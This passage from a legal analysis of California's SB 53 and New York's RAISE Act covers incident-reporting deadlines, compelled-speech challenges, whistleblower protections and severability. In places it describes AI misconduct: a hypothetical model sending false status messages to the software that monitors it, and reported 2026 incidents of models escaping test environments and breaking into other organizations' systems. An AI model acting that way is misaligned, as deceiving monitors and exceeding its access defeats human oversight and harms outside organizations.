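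Most of xAI's brief is about publication. xAI warns that a secret loses its value once competitors can read it, and that disclosure can't be undone. These arguments are much weaker against a report sent through a secure portal and kept among a few officials. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) likewise objects to a rule that lets the government make businesses "generate and publish" narratives about their products.

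However, one of xAI's arguments would reach confidential filings. The company says the lenient tests for commercial speech apply only when a business is already speaking, as in an advertisement, and that a state should normally face strict scrutiny when it makes a silent company speak. That would cover a developer that reports an incident only because the state requires it. It would also cover a business filing a tax return, so the Supreme Court would need an exception for ordinary government forms if it accepted the argument. Incident reports would probably fall within any sensible exception, but it's harder to say whether quarterly forecasts of catastrophe would.

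On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, whether it should take the case. The justices do this in only about a dozen cases each term, according to Morgan (2026) in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*. Morgan, a lawyer at a group that opposes the Oregon law, quotes an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 percent of these cases. That looks too high, since older counts put the figure closer to a third. As of early December 2026, there was no known brief from the Solicitor General or decision on the petition.

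The Solicitor General's brief could be the clearest sign yet of the Justice Department's view of compelled reporting. If the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the Oregon ruling would remain binding on federal trial judges in California. If it took the case and ruled for PhRMA because Oregon publishes the reports, the decision would threaten SB 53's public risk summaries much more than anything developers file confidentially.

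### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose a developer discovers an incident at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, three days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and immediately recognizes it as a critical safety incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Who must hear about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday, January 5 | A suitable authority, such as the police |
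| New York | 72 hours | 9:00 a.m. on Thursday, January 7 | DIGIT |
| California | 15 days | Tuesday, January 19 | Office of Emergency Services |

The 24-hour period starts when the developer discovers the imminent danger, which may be later than when it discovers the incident. A call to the police probably doesn't replace the ordinary report, because the state office that collects those reports may never learn of the call.

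New York's reporting period starts with either a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the statute doesn't say which counts if they come at different times. The natural reading is that the earlier one counts. The bill's sponsor seems to agree, explaining in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. On that reading, if engineers first had enough evidence for a reasonable belief at 10:00 p.m. on Sunday, January 3, the report would be due at 10:00 p.m. on Wednesday.

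A real incident would rarely be so clear at the start. A security team might find on Monday morning that a model working inside the company has been sending false status messages to the software that monitors it. By Thursday the company may have to decide whether the model was deceiving it or a software update had corrupted the messages, and whether the behavior shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It would also have to explain in writing why the event qualifies. If it concludes on January 12 that the update was to blame, it might already have told New York that the model was deceptive, while California would never have required a report.

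Both statutes let a developer amend its report, which reduces the harm from an early mistake. The developer can also describe its doubts in the first version. The penalties still encourage companies to report too much, because a large developer can be fined for wrongly failing to report, but a false alarm reported reasonably and in good faith doesn't violate the ban on misleading statements.

The deadlines are fixed periods, such as New York's 72 hours, so they aren't vague. The reasonable-belief standard already appears in a 2022 federal statute on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which also sets a 72-hour limit. New York's Department of Financial Services gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident once they determine that one has occurred. The reasonable-belief standard may even help New York against a vagueness claim, because it lets a company defend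 a reasonable decision not to report.

Any vagueness problem therefore comes from the wording of the deception category, not from New York's shorter deadline. But a judge already troubled by that wording might be more willing to block the category in New York than in California, because companies have less time in New York to work out whether it applies.

### Did anyone report the incidents of 2026?

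No developer is known to have filed a critical safety incident report under SB 53 about any event in 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody filed one, because the reports are confidential and California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

The year's best-known incidents apparently didn't have to be reported. During the summer, AI models from several companies escaped their test environments and got into other organizations' computer systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that none of these incidents triggered the law and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. A break-in can be serious without causing the kinds of harm the law covers or involving deception of the developer.

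OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, Pho reports. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

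A wider reporting duty wouldn't necessarily be easier to challenge. OpenAI's proposed category would cover many more events than the current law, but a company could often tell whether it applied by checking access logs. The existing deception category covers few events, but each one requires a judgment about catastrophe. Ziosi et al. say in their November report on SB 53 that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A list of concrete events would probably serve that purpose better and be safer in court.

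If a court required California to show that incident reports work, a challenger could point out that the current law did not cover the most prominent incidents of its first year. The state could reply that a narrow duty burdens companies less, and that lawmakers are allowed to address the worst events first.

### Complying through a federal rule

Developers may eventually be able to meet both states' incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state office has designated. The standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer tells the office that it intends to follow the standard, violating the standard also violates state law.

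The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to the state. New York would still get copies, but California doesn't require them, so its emergency services office might receive nothing.

No existing federal rule is an obvious match. The 2022 cyberattack statute protects critical infrastructure and has no category for a model that deceives its developer. The AI reporting standard that President Trump told the FCC to consider would be a better candidate, if the agency adopts one. The state offices also don't have to designate anything. Even if they did, large developers would still have to send the states their internal-use summaries, because the option covers only incident reports.

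This option would lighten the duty and weaken complaints about conflicting rules. It would do little for a company that objects to compelled speech, because a federal agency would require much the same report. It could also cause California some trouble under strict scrutiny, because a challenger could ask why the state needs to compel the report at all if it is willing to go without its own copy. California could answer that it gives up its copy only when another government is already watching for the same danger.

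### The five questions

| Question | Incident report | Internal-use summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact or judgment? | Mostly fact if someone was hurt; much more judgment in cases of deception without injury | Tests are facts; conclusions about future risk are judgments |
| Own conduct or others'? | The company's own model, although an outsider may have caused the incident | The company's own use of its own model |
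| Tied to a product or not? | Usually, although the model may be unreleased | Weakly, since the model may never be for sale |
| Own terms or the state's? | A short account in the company's words, under the state's definition of an incident | The company's own assessment, of a risk that the state defined |
| Published or filed confidentially? | Filed confidentially | Filed confidentially |

A free-speech challenge to the duty to report deaths, injuries and catastrophes would almost certainly fail in either state. The duty to report incidents in the deception category is easier to challenge, but more for vagueness than for compelled speech.

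The outcome of a challenge to the internal-use summaries is harder to predict, because the Oregon ruling and *NetChoice* support different outcomes. In California, a developer that objected to sending the state its conclusions about risk might have about a one-in-three chance of getting an early order blocking that requirement. The chance would be lower in New York, where *NetChoice* isn't binding and DIGIT could limit the summaries to tests, results and safeguards.

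## Whistleblower protections and reporting channels

A developer's employees may know about a danger that the company leaves out of its reports to the state. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report such dangers, while New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent. SB 53's whistleblower rules mostly limit what a company can do to its staff and require it to say very little, so they are much harder to challenge as compelled speech than the publishing duties.

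### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. They protect only "covered employees," whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this term could cover only a few members of a safety team or anyone who works on information security.

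The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident supports the wider reading. In the California Legislature's text, the definition includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, but a developer must report a theft to the state only if it leads to death or injury. So engineers who guard the weights would have a good argument that the law covers them.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says they do, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that contractors were removed before the final vote. The omission matters because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities.

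SB 53 protects a covered employee only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's transparency and reporting rules. Labor Code section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to the right person inside the company, so SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting dangerous activities that break no law.

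| What the employee reports, and to whom | Covered employee | Other employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | Protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |
| A violation of SB 53, to the same people | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Either one, to a journalist or a private safety group | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

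A developer can't use a nondisclosure agreement to prevent the protected reports, though it can still use one to stop employees from talking to a newspaper. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

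SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation, although the older statute allows penalties of up to $10,000. A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat to a developer. A judge must grant suitable early relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules, and that relief stays in force during an appeal.

### Why most of this regulates conduct

Firing someone is conduct, even though a manager usually does it with words. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court cited the federal ban on job discrimination as an example of a law that regulates conduct without violating the First Amendment. A ban on firing an employee for calling the attorney general is much the same. The ban on gag contracts limits a company's power to silence other people and doesn't require the company to say anything.

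Employers sometimes win speech claims against retaliation laws. In September 2025 a federal judge blocked a California law that forbade employers to punish workers for skipping meetings about the employer's views on politics, religion or unions. The judge thought that the law probably targeted employers' speech on those subjects and that federal labor law probably overrode it. SB 53 is different because its protection depends on what an employee reports, so a developer can still call a staff meeting to explain why it dismisses catastrophic risk.

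A developer might also claim a right to choose employees who share its message. In 2023 the Second Circuit let an anti-abortion pregnancy center pursue such a claim against a New York law protecting employees' reproductive decisions. The center existed to spread a message that employees could undermine by their own choices. A company that sells AI models would have trouble showing that a confidential report about a security failure changes its message.

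### The notice to employees

The duty to tell covered employees about their rights is the clearest example of compelled speech in these rules. A developer can either post a notice in every workplace and also inform new and remote employees, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and get an acknowledgment. SB 53 doesn't prescribe the wording. A short notice might read, "If your job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, you may report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, and we may not punish you for it."

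Employers have posted notices like this for decades, on the minimum wage, workplace safety and job discrimination. California already required employers to post a list of employees' rights under its general whistleblower laws. In *Lake Butler Apparel v. Secretary of Labor* (1975), the Fifth Circuit rejected an employer's First Amendment objection to a federal safety poster. The D.C. Circuit cited that case in 2003 when it upheld an order requiring federal contractors to post notices about employees' right not to join a union, observing that employers have only a limited right to stay silent about workplace rights.

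The best precedent for a challenger is *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule requiring most private employers to post a notice about the right to unionize. The National Labor Relations Board wrote the notice and treated failure to post it as an unfair labor practice. Employers complained that the notice favored unions. The court relied on a section of federal labor law that protects employers' noncoercive speech, which it interpreted using First Amendment cases on compelled speech.

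That ruling would help a developer only a little. It relied on a section of labor law that limits the federal labor board, not California, and SB 53 lets the company write its own notice. The Fourth Circuit struck down the same federal rule because Congress hadn't authorized the board to issue it, but California's legislature imposed the notice duty itself.

A developer can describe a legal right in the notice without agreeing that a danger exists, just as an employer can post a notice about discrimination without admitting to it. The developer could object that the notice has to mention catastrophic risk, which might suggest to its staff that the company is dangerous, but it could add that it considers such a catastrophe very unlikely.

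Which test a court would use is less clear. *Zauderer* developed from advertising, and employees aren't customers, although a job is a commercial relationship. Applying strict scrutiny to every compelled statement outside advertising would make both the notice and the minimum-wage poster harder to defend. A judge would probably avoid that result by applying *Zauderer* or by treating workplace notices as an established exception.

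The monthly updates also compel speech, though only to the person who made the report. A developer has to explain the status of its investigation and what it has done, but a factual statement such as "We have interviewed two engineers and haven't yet reached a conclusion" could be enough. It doesn't have to say whether it thinks the employee was right. The quarterly reports to directors are internal business records, and companies have no obvious free-speech interest in hiding complaints from their own boards.

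### Trade secrets, federal law and vagueness

An employee who reports a danger may reveal a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a wider range of reports. Suppose a researcher sends the attorney general test results showing that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, but the company has broken no law. SB 53 would bar the company from firing the researcher for doing so, but the federal immunity might not apply.

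The developer could sue the researcher under federal trade-secret law and argue that California can't treat the lawsuit as illegal retaliation. It might win, but SB 53 doesn't apply only to the extent that it conflicts with federal law, so a win would affect that kind of lawsuit and leave the ban on firing in place. A claim that California had taken the secret without compensation would also be hard to win, because public-records law exempts employee reports and officials must consider trade-secret risks before sharing them. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for employees on classified projects.

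Overlap with federal whistleblower law is an even weaker objection. Federal law already protects some whistleblowers, such as employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders, but it generally doesn't prevent states from protecting them too. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a worker at a nuclear fuel plant said the company had punished her for reporting safety violations. The Supreme Court unanimously let her bring a claim under state law, even though a federal statute already protected nuclear whistleblowers. A frontier developer would have a weaker case than General Electric did, since the federal government regulates nuclear safety far more closely than AI safety.

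A vagueness claim would be stronger. Few people can calculate whether a flaw in a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count. It also notes that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the anonymous channel but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. An employee who sincerely but unreasonably feared a catastrophe could therefore use the channel, lose anonymity, and have no retaliation claim under SB 53.

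Most of this uncertainty falls on employees, who have to guess whether the law will protect them. A developer can avoid it by not punishing anyone for reporting a danger through the listed channels, and by sending the notice to its whole staff if it isn't sure who is covered. California's general whistleblower law already used the "reasonable cause to believe" standard, so judges have experience with it.

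SB 53's rules on early court orders could raise a separate due process objection, because a developer might have to reinstate a fired employee before trial. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the temporary reinstatement of a truck driver who had complained about safety, as long as the employer was first told of the evidence and had a chance to respond. SB 53 requires notice to the employer, and a judge could also have the evidence disclosed and hear the employer's response before ordering reinstatement.

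### Protection in New York

New York's general labor law (Labor Law Section 740) protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger.

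New York's protection is in some ways broader than SB 53's. It covers individual contractors and former employees, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger to even one person can be enough for a report to qualify. An engineer in New York who reported that a model might kill ten people could be protected, while the same report in California would fall below SB 53's threshold. But unlike SB 53, New York doesn't require an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

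A lawsuit against the RAISE Act therefore couldn't remove New York's whistleblower protections. A developer would have to challenge section 740, which also requires employers to post a notice of employees' rights. Section 740 applies to hospitals, restaurants and banks as well as AI companies, so the developer couldn't claim that New York had singled out frontier AI.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information." OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

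The researchers disagree. Balesni said OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak reported being told the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to OpenAI on October 29.

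None of the three researchers is known to have invoked SB 53, and the law might not help them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who says California protects reports made to the government or inside a company, but not to private outsiders. METR is a private organization, so SB 53 doesn't protect what an employee tells it. The researchers posted their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups after the firings, so the letter can't have caused them.

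The employees OpenAI fired would have a better claim if they had earlier warned a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. If they showed that the warning contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. That dispute would be about OpenAI's motives and would probably have little to do with the First Amendment.

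The House letter also describes an episode that comes closer to what SB 53 protects. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Employees can make protected reports to executives. But to be protected, these two might still have needed to connect the poor monitoring to a possible catastrophe, and California concluded that even the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident.

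These limits make the law less useful to employees but easier to defend in court. A law protecting employees who gave internal documents to any safety group they chose would raise much more serious trade-secret objections.

### The five questions

The bans on retaliation and gag contracts don't require a developer to speak, so the five questions apply only to the notice and the monthly updates.

| Question | Notice to employees | Monthly updates |
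| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact or judgment? | Fact: what the law protects | Fact: the status of an investigation and the steps taken |
| Own conduct or others'? | What the company may not do to its employees | The company's response to a report |
| Tied to a product or not? | Tied to a job rather than a product | Tied to a job rather than a product |
| Own terms or the state's? | The company's wording, describing rights the state created | The company's own account |
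| Published or filed confidentially? | Shown or sent to employees | Sent to the person who made the report |

The ban on retaliation is probably the duty least open to constitutional challenge in either law, followed closely by the ban on contracts that stop employees from reporting. These bans only limit how a company treats its employees, while even the duty to report a death makes it write something for the state. The required notice to employees about their rights is slightly more open to challenge because it compels speech, but the chance that a court would block it looks lower than 5%.

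## What would survive if one duty were struck down

The ban on retaliation would be very hard to challenge directly, but a court can strike down a valid duty along with an invalid one if it decides that the valid duty can't work alone or that legislators wouldn't have wanted it alone. The severability clauses in both laws make this unlikely for most duties. The main exception would be a ruling against the safety framework requirement, because several other provisions depend on it.

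### How a court decides what stays

Severability is a question of state law, even in federal court. In California, a severability clause normally leads a court to keep the valid part of a law. But that part must still pass three tests, which Judge Smith set out in the 2024 *NetChoice* decision on California's children's code:

- **Grammatical:** Can the court remove the invalid part without affecting the wording of the rest?
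- **Functional:** Can the rest operate by itself?
- **Volitional:** Would the legislature have passed the rest if it had known that part of the law would fail?

The invalid duty in that case was to assess harm to children. The court also blocked the provisions that referred to the assessments, because they no longer made sense. It saw no reason to block a working group on children's privacy, which could do its job without any assessments.

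The hard question was whether the rest of the law could survive without the 90-day grace period it gave businesses to fix a violation. The grace period depended on the assessments and fell with them, and legislators might not have let the state sue businesses without it. The trial judge later decided that nothing else in the law could survive. In March 2026 Smith disagreed, finding that NetChoice hadn't shown it was likely to win on that point.

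That ruling helps California because the challenger must show early in the case that the rest of a law should fall. But the children's code had no severability clause, and the dispute took years. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the state agreed to pause enforcement after the first appeal. More than three years after the legislature passed the code, California still wasn't enforcing parts of it that no appeals court had found invalid.

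SB 53's severability clause protects both its "provisions" and their "applications." A court could therefore leave a duty in force but stop the state from using it to demand opinions. New York's clause protects every remaining "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" but doesn't mention applications. The difference may not matter much, because federal courts generally prefer to block only a law's unconstitutional applications when they can.

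The RAISE Act's severability clause is in the amending act and still applies, although the New York State Senate's index of the codified law lists no severability section. Since 1920, New York's highest court has asked whether legislators would have wanted the rest of a law enforced without the invalid part, which is much like California's volitional test.

### The warning from *Sanchez*

*Sanchez* left the trial judge to decide whether SB 253's rule on companies' own emissions, which is probably valid, can survive without its rule on supply-chain emissions, which probably isn't. WilmerHale calls this the most consequential open question in the case, because a ruling that it can't survive could block all of SB 253, including the reports that were due the day after the *Sanchez* ruling. California's lawyer had agreed that the trial court could take up the question, according to Foley & Lardner's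 *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

The rest of SB 253 has a good chance of surviving if the supply-chain reporting duty is struck down. Companies had to report their own emissions from 2026 and supply-chain emissions only from 2027, so the legislature expected the law to work for a year without the supply-chain figures. The business groups could reply that legislators accepted only a temporary gap.

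SB 53 has no staggered schedule, but its duties are easier to separate. In AGORA's copy of the text, the legislature justifies incident reporting on its own terms, saying that officials need prompt warning of danger. It also names whistleblower protection and public disclosure as separate "key instruments." A challenger would struggle to show that the legislature wanted these protections only as a package.

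### Three possible rulings

The table compares three rulings: one against the public risk summaries, one against the whole framework duty, and one that applies strict scrutiny to every compelled AI disclosure.

| Duty | Risk summaries fall | Framework duty falls | Strict scrutiny for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Stays | Falls | Companies probably still write and follow one, but needn't publish it |
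| Product facts | Stay | Stay | Probably fall |
| Public risk summaries | Fall | Probably fall too | Fall |
| Internal-use summaries | Stay | Stay, but may be empty | Probably fall |
| Incident reports | Stay | Stay | Probably stay where people are hurt or in danger |
| Ban on false statements | Stays | Stays, except the rule about frameworks | Mostly stays |
| Whistleblower rules (California) | Stay | Stay, with fewer violations to report | Bans on retaliation and gag contracts stay |
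| Registration (New York) | Stays | Stays | Probably stays |

**If the risk summaries were struck down,** there would be little effect on the rest of the statute, because they have their own paragraph and few other provisions refer to it. A court could also strike down only the item on "results" and still require companies to report which assessments they made, whether outsiders took part and what other steps they took.

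Without the public reports, the framework would remain, but compliance with it would be harder to check. A company could promise to test every model for bioweapons risk, and the public would no longer get a report on whether it had done so. The state would still receive confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, but nothing comparable about the risks of releasing them to millions of people.

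**If the framework duty were struck down,** more of the law would fall with it. The rules on updating the framework, the ban on misdescribing compliance with it and the penalty for breaking it would have nothing to apply to. The risk summaries would probably fall too, because they cover assessments conducted under the framework. The duty to send internal-use summaries would survive because it doesn't mention the framework. But it covers "any assessment" a company makes, and without a framework a company might not make any.

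A court might block only the duty to publish the framework. California courts can sever a phrase or even a single word from a statute, so a company could still have to "write, implement, comply with" a document that nobody outside the company has seen. That duty would be valid but weak, because a company could quietly relax a rule the day before it would have broken it. The attorney general could demand the document in an investigation, but neither statute requires companies to submit it.

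New York could fix this through DIGIT's rulemaking power, but California would have to amend SB 53.

A ruling against one of the framework's ten topics could cause a smaller version of the same problem. The topic on mitigations refers to assessments made under the topic on thresholds. If a court struck down the thresholds topic, it would have to drop the mitigations topic as well or interpret it as covering whatever assessments a company makes.

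If a court applied strict scrutiny to every compelled AI disclosure, some of the most harmless duties would be among the first to be struck down. Helping customers find out which languages a model supports is useful, but it is hardly a compelling interest. The duty to report an imminent threat within 24 hours would have the best chance of surviving among the compelled disclosures, because preventing deaths is a compelling interest and officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about. The duty to report deception that hurt nobody would have a much worse chance.

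If a court struck down the public disclosure duties, a challenger could argue that a law named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act serves no purpose without them. The incident reports and whistleblower rules would probably survive that argument because they serve other purposes. New York would keep its registry and fee, but the office they support would have much less to supervise.

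This ruling is the least likely of the three. *Sanchez* applied intermediate scrutiny to emissions reports, and later three-judge Ninth Circuit panels would have to follow it. A larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court could adopt a stricter rule.

### Whom an order would protect

If xAI won a preliminary injunction against the duty to publish risk summaries, California couldn't enforce that duty against xAI until the case ended. OpenAI and Google would still have to publish their summaries.

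An order won by a trade group protects more companies. On September 15, 2025, the business groups in *Sanchez* asked the Ninth Circuit to block both climate laws during their appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. The court blocked SB 261 on November 18, about six weeks before the first reports were due. The Ninth Circuit's two-sentence order, *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025), doesn't specify whom it protects. But the groups had asked the court to protect only their members, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* explains. California's air regulator then told all companies that it wouldn't enforce the January deadline. The attorney general could make a similar announcement about SB 53 but wouldn't have to.

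A court's reasoning can help companies that its order doesn't cover. If the Ninth Circuit held that the risk summaries compel opinions from every developer, federal trial judges in California would have to follow that holding, and other companies could get their own orders quickly. A ruling based on xAI's particular circumstances would help them much less.

Even after a broad ruling, a company without its own court order would risk penalties if it stopped publishing. The attorney general could seek them in state court, where judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of the Constitution. A company with an order would still face some risk, because the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether a state can seek penalties for what a company did under a preliminary injunction if the company later loses.

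NetChoice sought an order against the whole children's code by arguing that every duty was invalid because the definition of which businesses the code covered depended on the content of their websites. In the 2026 decision, Smith rejected this argument because NetChoice hadn't worked out everything the code applied to. The argument would be even harder to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose coverage depends on computing power and revenue.

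### How legislators could repair a duty

Legislators could change a legally vulnerable duty before anyone sues or after a court blocks it. For example, Morrison Foerster notes that California may consider new climate disclosure bills in 2027. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect disclosures to AI products, and avoid requiring companies to adopt the government's framing of contested issues.

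Asking for facts would help the risk summaries most. Tying disclosures to products would help the safety framework, which currently applies to a company as a whole. A state could require a company to post, with each new model, the safety rules for that model, but the public would then learn little about models used only internally.

A state could avoid imposing its own framing by letting each company name and define the severe risks it tests for. A developer that worried more about mass surveillance than about models escaping could write about surveillance. Companies would be harder to compare, and each could choose the risks on which it looks best. The state could keep its own definition for incident reports, since companies need a common rule for when to file them.

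Legislators have two further options, and both would cost the public more.

The state could require a company to publish whatever safety policies it already has, without specifying which topics they must cover. This would build on the suggestion in *X Corp.* that a state may require such disclosure. But a company with no policy would have nothing to publish, and other companies would have a reason to write less down. The public would lose the most information about careless developers.

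Under one option, a company would publish its test results and send its conclusions about risk to the state confidentially. The 2024 *NetChoice* decision gives this option some support. Smith wrote that requiring businesses to measure certain risks and report them to the government "might not create a problem." He objected to the children's code because the risk it covered was exposure to disfavored speech.

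The same opinion warns that confidentiality makes a report less useful for informing the public. A state that moved its risk summaries into private filings would need to justify them by a purpose other than transparency, such as helping emergency officials prepare. Outside groups could no longer compare a company's conclusions with its test results, so the public would have to trust those officials to notice a bad assessment.

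### A rewritten clause

Section 22757.12(c)(2)(B) of SB 53 requires a summary of "the results of those assessments." Legislators could replace it with something like this:

> For each safety test the developer completed on the model before release, the developer shall state the name and date of the test, the model's score, any limit the developer set for that score in advance, and any safeguard the developer added because of the result. A developer that completed no tests shall say so. This subparagraph does not require an opinion about how likely, severe or acceptable any risk is.

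The new version lists only things a company did or measured. Its last sentence should prevent the attorney general from penalizing a company for leaving out its conclusions.

The preceding item would also need to change, because it refers to assessments of "catastrophic risks," a category the state defined. It could refer to "safety tests of the model" instead.

The new clause would let a company choose easy tests and report excellent scores, and the ban on misleading statements would cover only some of these cases. A state could require specific tests, which would make the results easier to compare. But it would then be choosing which dangers matter, and a skeptical developer could object to that too.

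### What companies would publish anyway

Without either law, companies would almost certainly keep publishing the product facts, because customers need them. Most large developers would probably also keep publishing system cards and safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, promised to publish frameworks, but no court can make them keep that promise, and a company could shorten its framework at any time.

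If a court struck down one of these duties, Illinois law could partly replace it. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which would require safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports and yearly outside audits from 2028. The law firm Akerman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. A Ninth Circuit ruling against SB 53 wouldn't bind federal judges in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act would also continue to apply to companies that offer their models there, and the First Amendment doesn't limit it. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to European regulators. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, also agreed to write a safety framework and a report on each model. They send these documents to regulators and need to publish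 summaries only when that is necessary to deal with the risks.
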